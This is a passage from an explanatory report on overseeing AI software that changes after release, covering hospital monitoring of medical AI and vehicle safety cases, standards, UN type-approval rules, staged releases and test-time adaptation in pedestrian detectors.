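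Hospitals worry about the work monitoring would give them. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) responded to the FDA's earlier request on real-world performance on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the association wanted the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices, fit new duties into existing rules and address shortages of infrastructure and resources.

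Hospitals that build their own models may need different rules. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory system for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. These hospitals can often repair a model faster than a company can, but the team that built it may also be the only one checking it.

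Monitoring medical AI after release can justify lighter checks beforehand only if the monitoring is funded. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI into real-world use during 2026. He thinks this could benefit patients and developers, but only if the monitoring is enforced by regulators and properly funded.

Adverse-event reports cost less than audits but reveal silent errors poorly. Suppose software misses 20 cancers a year at one hospital. If doctors discover half of these, connect a quarter of those to the software and report a tenth of those, the regulator will get one report every four years on average. If the misses double, it will get one every two years, which is too few for anyone to see a trend.

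Across 100 such hospitals, reports would rise from about 25 a year to 50, which a regulator or a national network like ECRI's could notice. But news coverage can also double the number of reports, so a regulator would still need an audit to determine the cause.

The FDA recognises part of this problem. In its guidance on change control plans, it asks makers how they will track wrong diagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event. It also asks makers with no plan to monitor performance in use to explain why they do not need one. These questions are recommendations and apply only to makers that seek a change control plan.

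Someone at the hospital must also be able to act on the result. Schabacker advises that before introducing a device, hospitals should decide who can override it, who can suspend its use across a department and who can declare it safe to use again. He is sceptical of relying on a clinician who glances at each X-ray, because the hospital would still not know how often clinicians catch the software's serious errors.

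## Safety standards and regulation for changing vehicle software

Medical regulators can authorise a list of future changes along with a device. The newest vehicle rules rely more on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some of that evidence comes from tests of one version of the software, so after each update the carmaker must work out how much of the argument still holds.

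### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a carmaker wants a camera-based pedestrian detector to trigger the brakes in town. At 50 km/h the car travels 13.9 metres a second. If the system takes half a second to respond and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 21 metres

The carmaker adds a margin and decides that the detector must find pedestrians at 30 metres. The table shows a much simplified safety case.

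| Part | Content | After the parameters change |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who are 30 metres ahead in the car's path | Same target, but no longer proven |
| Conditions of use | Town streets up to 50 km/h, by day or under street lights, without fog or snow | Still apply |
| Evidence on detection | No misses in 3,000 recorded encounters | Lapses |
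| Evidence on braking | Track tests show that the car stops within 21 metres | Holds if the response time is the same |
| Assumption to watch: the car notices when it has left these conditions | A monitor compares the detector's confidence with a set threshold | Lapses, because the new version may have a different range of confidence |
| Assumption to watch: real encounters resemble the recorded ones | Engineers check a random sample from customers' cars | Needs checking whether or not the model changes |

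To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, a carmaker would need about 3,000 independent encounters with no misses, or about 4,750 with one miss. A detector that missed 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss.

The recordings are still useful after an update because their labels are still correct. Engineers can test the new version on any recordings they did not use to train it or to choose between candidates. They also need to check results for each group of pedestrians as well as the total, since a new version might find more pedestrians overall but miss wheelchair users whom the old one found. In June 2026 Canada proposed adding this kind of regression to a UN catalogue of AI risks in vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

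Test-time adaptation could update the model 108,000 times in an hour of driving, and the evidence on detection would no longer be valid after each update. The carmaker would instead have to show that every version the adaptation could produce meets the claim.

### What the standards ask

ISO 26262, the established standard for vehicle electronics, covers faults such as a broken chip, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a camera can work as designed and still record a white patch of glare where a pedestrian is standing. Under ISO 21448, the carmaker looks for conditions that trigger such errors, tests the system in them, reduces the risk and keeps looking for unknown triggering conditions after release. Retraining can create new weaknesses as well as remove old ones, so the carmaker has to repeat much of this work for each new version.

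ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it addresses inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors, and describes properties of AI systems that a carmaker can use to build a safety argument. It covers machine learning in general and does not distinguish between fixed and adaptive models, so a carmaker could use it for either, but would find it much harder to supply the evidence for a model that changes while driving.

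UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it does not apply to driver assistance systems such as Tesla's. The third edition added self-driving lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard gives criteria for judging a safety case but does not prescribe what one should look like, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*.

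UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators, measurements that test a claim in the safety case against experience on the road. For the pedestrian detector, one indicator could be how often the camera software fails to report something that radar detects moving at walking pace within 30 metres. If this happens more often than the safety case allows, the carmaker has to investigate, even if there has been no crash.

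*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for self-driving cars, and that UL 4600 and ISO 5083 fill the gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN expert group's reading list in April 2026 still included the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 and the 2025 edition of ISO/TS 5083.

### How an update gets approved

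Many countries, including those of the EU, use type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. For software changes they apply UN Regulation No. 156, which covers both the updates and the carmaker's system for managing them. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* names ISO 24089 as the closest matching standard. In outline, an update goes through these steps:

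1. The carmaker checks whether the update affects anything that an authority has approved.
2. If it does, the carmaker takes the change to the authority, which can extend the existing approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval.
3. The carmaker records the new software version and sends it to the cars.

A new music player would normally need only the first step before release, while a retrained model for automatic braking would need further steps. *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the talks on vehicle rules, records that the carmakers' association OICA agreed that new versions of approved AI software need approval before release. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) advises that updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. A carmaker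 and an authority could still disagree about whether a change is significant if a retrained network has millions of new parameter values but much the same average score.

Cars with driver assistance fall under a separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which has applied since September 2024. It sets requirements for identifying the software and monitoring the system in operation.

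A model that adapts in each car would be difficult to identify. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, wanted inspectors to be able to test throughout a vehicle's life whether it has valid AI software (FIA, 2021). If two cars leave the factory with the same release and then adapt to different weather, they have the same version number but different models. An inspector could compare each car's parameters with the approved ones, but every adapted car would fail that check.

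Approval authorities also have trouble judging the models that carmakers submit. UNECE reports that the UK told the UN forum that several regulations require a functional safety assessment, although there is no UN framework for assessing AI in safety-critical systems. According to UNECE (2026), a UN working group on AI has until June 2027 to submit a formal document. Its *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists risks and examples of how to manage them.

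In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands suggested approving a carmaker's process for managing AI, including how it handles data, tests and changes, instead of re-approving the model after each update. This approach would speed up repairs and save authorities work they may lack the expertise to do. But a careful process can still produce a bad model. Medical change plans deal with this by setting acceptance limits for each planned change, and a vehicle scheme would need something similar.

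### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum on vehicle rules adopted its first global regulations for cars that perform the whole driving task. It adopted two texts because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and each country decides how far to adopt it in its own law.

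In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect within about a month, which is wrong for this regulation.

Both texts rely more on the carmaker's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The carmaker must define where and in what weather the system may drive, submit to audits and record safety-related data in the car. It must also monitor the cars in use, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and update its list of hazards with what it learns. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that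 the draft global text required the system to detect and respond to relevant objects but set no numerical standard. Two authorities could therefore demand different amounts of evidence for the same pedestrian detector.

The monitoring duty is the part that could reveal a silent failure, but its methods are immature. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) described safety assessment of cars in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

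The European Commission has tested two possible indicators, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision at the current speeds, on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash was compared with one stretch of normal driving, the crash scored as riskier 88% of the time on the distance measure and 83% on the time measure. The records come from a study of people driving ordinary cars, so it is unclear how well the results apply to automated ones. If the car calculates these indicators from its own detections, it also cannot record the distance to a pedestrian it never detects.

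Checking the log against another sensor or a random sample of video would help. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends that authorities require reports of safety-relevant incidents, along with the distances driven and the conditions, and suggests that reports of near misses may also be useful. With those figures, an authority could compare the rate of near misses in fog before and after an update. The report also advises changing and randomising test scenarios, because carmakers could otherwise tune a system to pass a known set.

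### Self-certification in the United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards and do not need approval before releasing new software. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall. This system allowed Tesla to correct its faulty braking release of October 2021 within two days, but it also meant that NHTSA was still asking in 2026 which cars had the update for glare.

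The UN text does not change US law. Federal standards must be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a flexible safety case. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the text into regulation, but the text could still influence what US officials and courts regard as good evidence of safety.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The new version may include chapters on safety cases, data monitoring and changes after release, and the agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles. For now, following UL 4600 is voluntary for US carmakers.

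### Trying out a new version

A carmaker can test a new version of its driving software in customers' cars before letting it drive. In shadow mode, the car runs both the old and new versions on the same images, but only the old one controls the car. Suppose the cars pass 10,000 pedestrians, and the old version misses 20 and the new one misses 15, including 12 that both miss. The versions then disagree about 11 pedestrians. Engineers who checked those recordings would learn that the new version misses five fewer people. They would not find the 12 that both versions missed, so they would not know whether the new version is good enough.

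As in tests on recorded drives, the new version's mistakes also cannot affect what the camera sees next.

In a staged release, the new version at first drives only a small share of cars. If 10,000 cars each cover 40 km a day, they drive 2.8 million km in a week. A fault that causes a crash once every million kilometres has a 94% chance of causing at least one in that week, and the carmaker can then withdraw the release before it reaches the remaining cars. For a fault that causes a crash once every 100 million kilometres, the chance is only 3%. The season also matters, because a release in July does not test the software in snow.

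The carmaker should choose at random which cars get a new release first, because volunteers may be more attentive than other drivers and correct more of the system's errors. It can then compare these cars with the remaining cars over the same weeks, so that bad weather affects both groups.

Staged release depends on every car in the group having the same model. If each car adapted separately, a week without problems in 10,000 cars would be weaker evidence about the next 10,000.

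### Containing errors on the road

Limiting how far a model may adapt can prevent the worst changes, but a limit measured from a moving reference point can still allow large drift. P²-TTA keeps each adjustable parameter within 0.005 of a running average of its earlier values. If that average moves a tenth of the way towards the latest value at each frame, a parameter could drift by 0.5 in 1,000 frames, or about 33 seconds. A limit measured from the source model's values would prevent this. Even then, 100 parameters, each set to the top or bottom of its range, have about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to test. A model with a single adjustable setting, such as a brightness correction with 11 steps, would need only 11 rounds of tests.

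An independent monitor can catch errors whatever their cause. Ferreira and colleagues stress that monitors should be simple so that they are reliable. Their example is an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. A car could make the same comparison with lidar or radar. Because this check does not use the pedestrian detector's parameters, it would still work after an update and could catch a collapsed model. But a simple rule may make the car brake for a plastic bag, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that requirements based on raw sensor data can be too conservative to use.

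Adding a second type of sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If a camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and radar misses 1 in 100, and the errors are independent, both miss only 1 in 100,000. But if a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss, such as a parked van hiding the pedestrian, both miss about 1 in 9,000. Two sensors also give little protection if a single adapting network combines their signals, because one bad update could affect how it uses both.

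The last resort is to stop the car safely, or to return control to a driver if there is one. Either works only if another part of the system has detected the problem. Stopping in a motorway lane in fog is also dangerous, so the car may need to reach the hard shoulder using the same perception system that has been judged unreliable. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed clearer UN rules for handing over control. These would require the system to alert the driver in more than one way, hand over gradually and stop the car safely by itself if there is too little time for a handover.

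### Should a car adapt while driving?

Several participants in UN discussions have supported freezing the software. FIA's position was "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed", and OICA, an association of carmakers, agreed on learning while driving. In 2023 the French expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it, while an expert from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, suggested a general ban on online learning in cars. The discussion followed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper by OICA and CLEPA, an association of suppliers.

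Their case is well supported. Test results apply to a known version, and investigators can run that version again after a crash. In experiments, some adapting models became far worse than the original model, particularly over long streams. An OICA expert also called "poisoned data" a major issue. Misleading images placed beside a road could influence every adapting car that passed, but engineers who retrain a model centrally have a chance to remove such images.

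The argument for adaptation comes mainly from researchers. Freezing the parameters does not make a car safe, as the crashes in glare show, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that nobody can test every condition in which such a system operates. Adaptation also reduced collisions in Fang and colleagues' simulator tests, and Sójka and colleagues' frozen-teacher method continued to outperform the unadapted model over many repeats of one sequence.

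This is evidence that limited adaptation can help, but not that it is safe enough for a car. The simulator tests were small, and Sójka and colleagues measured how well a model labelled images, not how well a car drove. The comparison with a fixed model also assumes that the car has to keep driving. If the safety case excludes dense fog, the car should stop or hand over control when it encounters it, and driving on with an adapting model would have to be safer than doing so. Adaptation might be useful in the seconds before the driver takes over, or if the car fails to recognise the fog.

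On present evidence, only tested versions of the software should control the car, but this still allows some adaptation. A carmaker could test four versions, for clear weather, rain, fog and snow, and let the software switch between them. Testing each version in all four kinds of weather, 16 combinations in total, would show what happens when the software selects the wrong one. Mixed conditions, such as fog on a snowy road, would still need separate tests.

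Researchers could also run an adapting model in shadow mode through a whole winter and label a random sample of the images. They would learn whether its detections improve or decline over months, without exposing anyone to its mistakes. They would still need a simulator or a closed track to test how the car behaves with that model in control.
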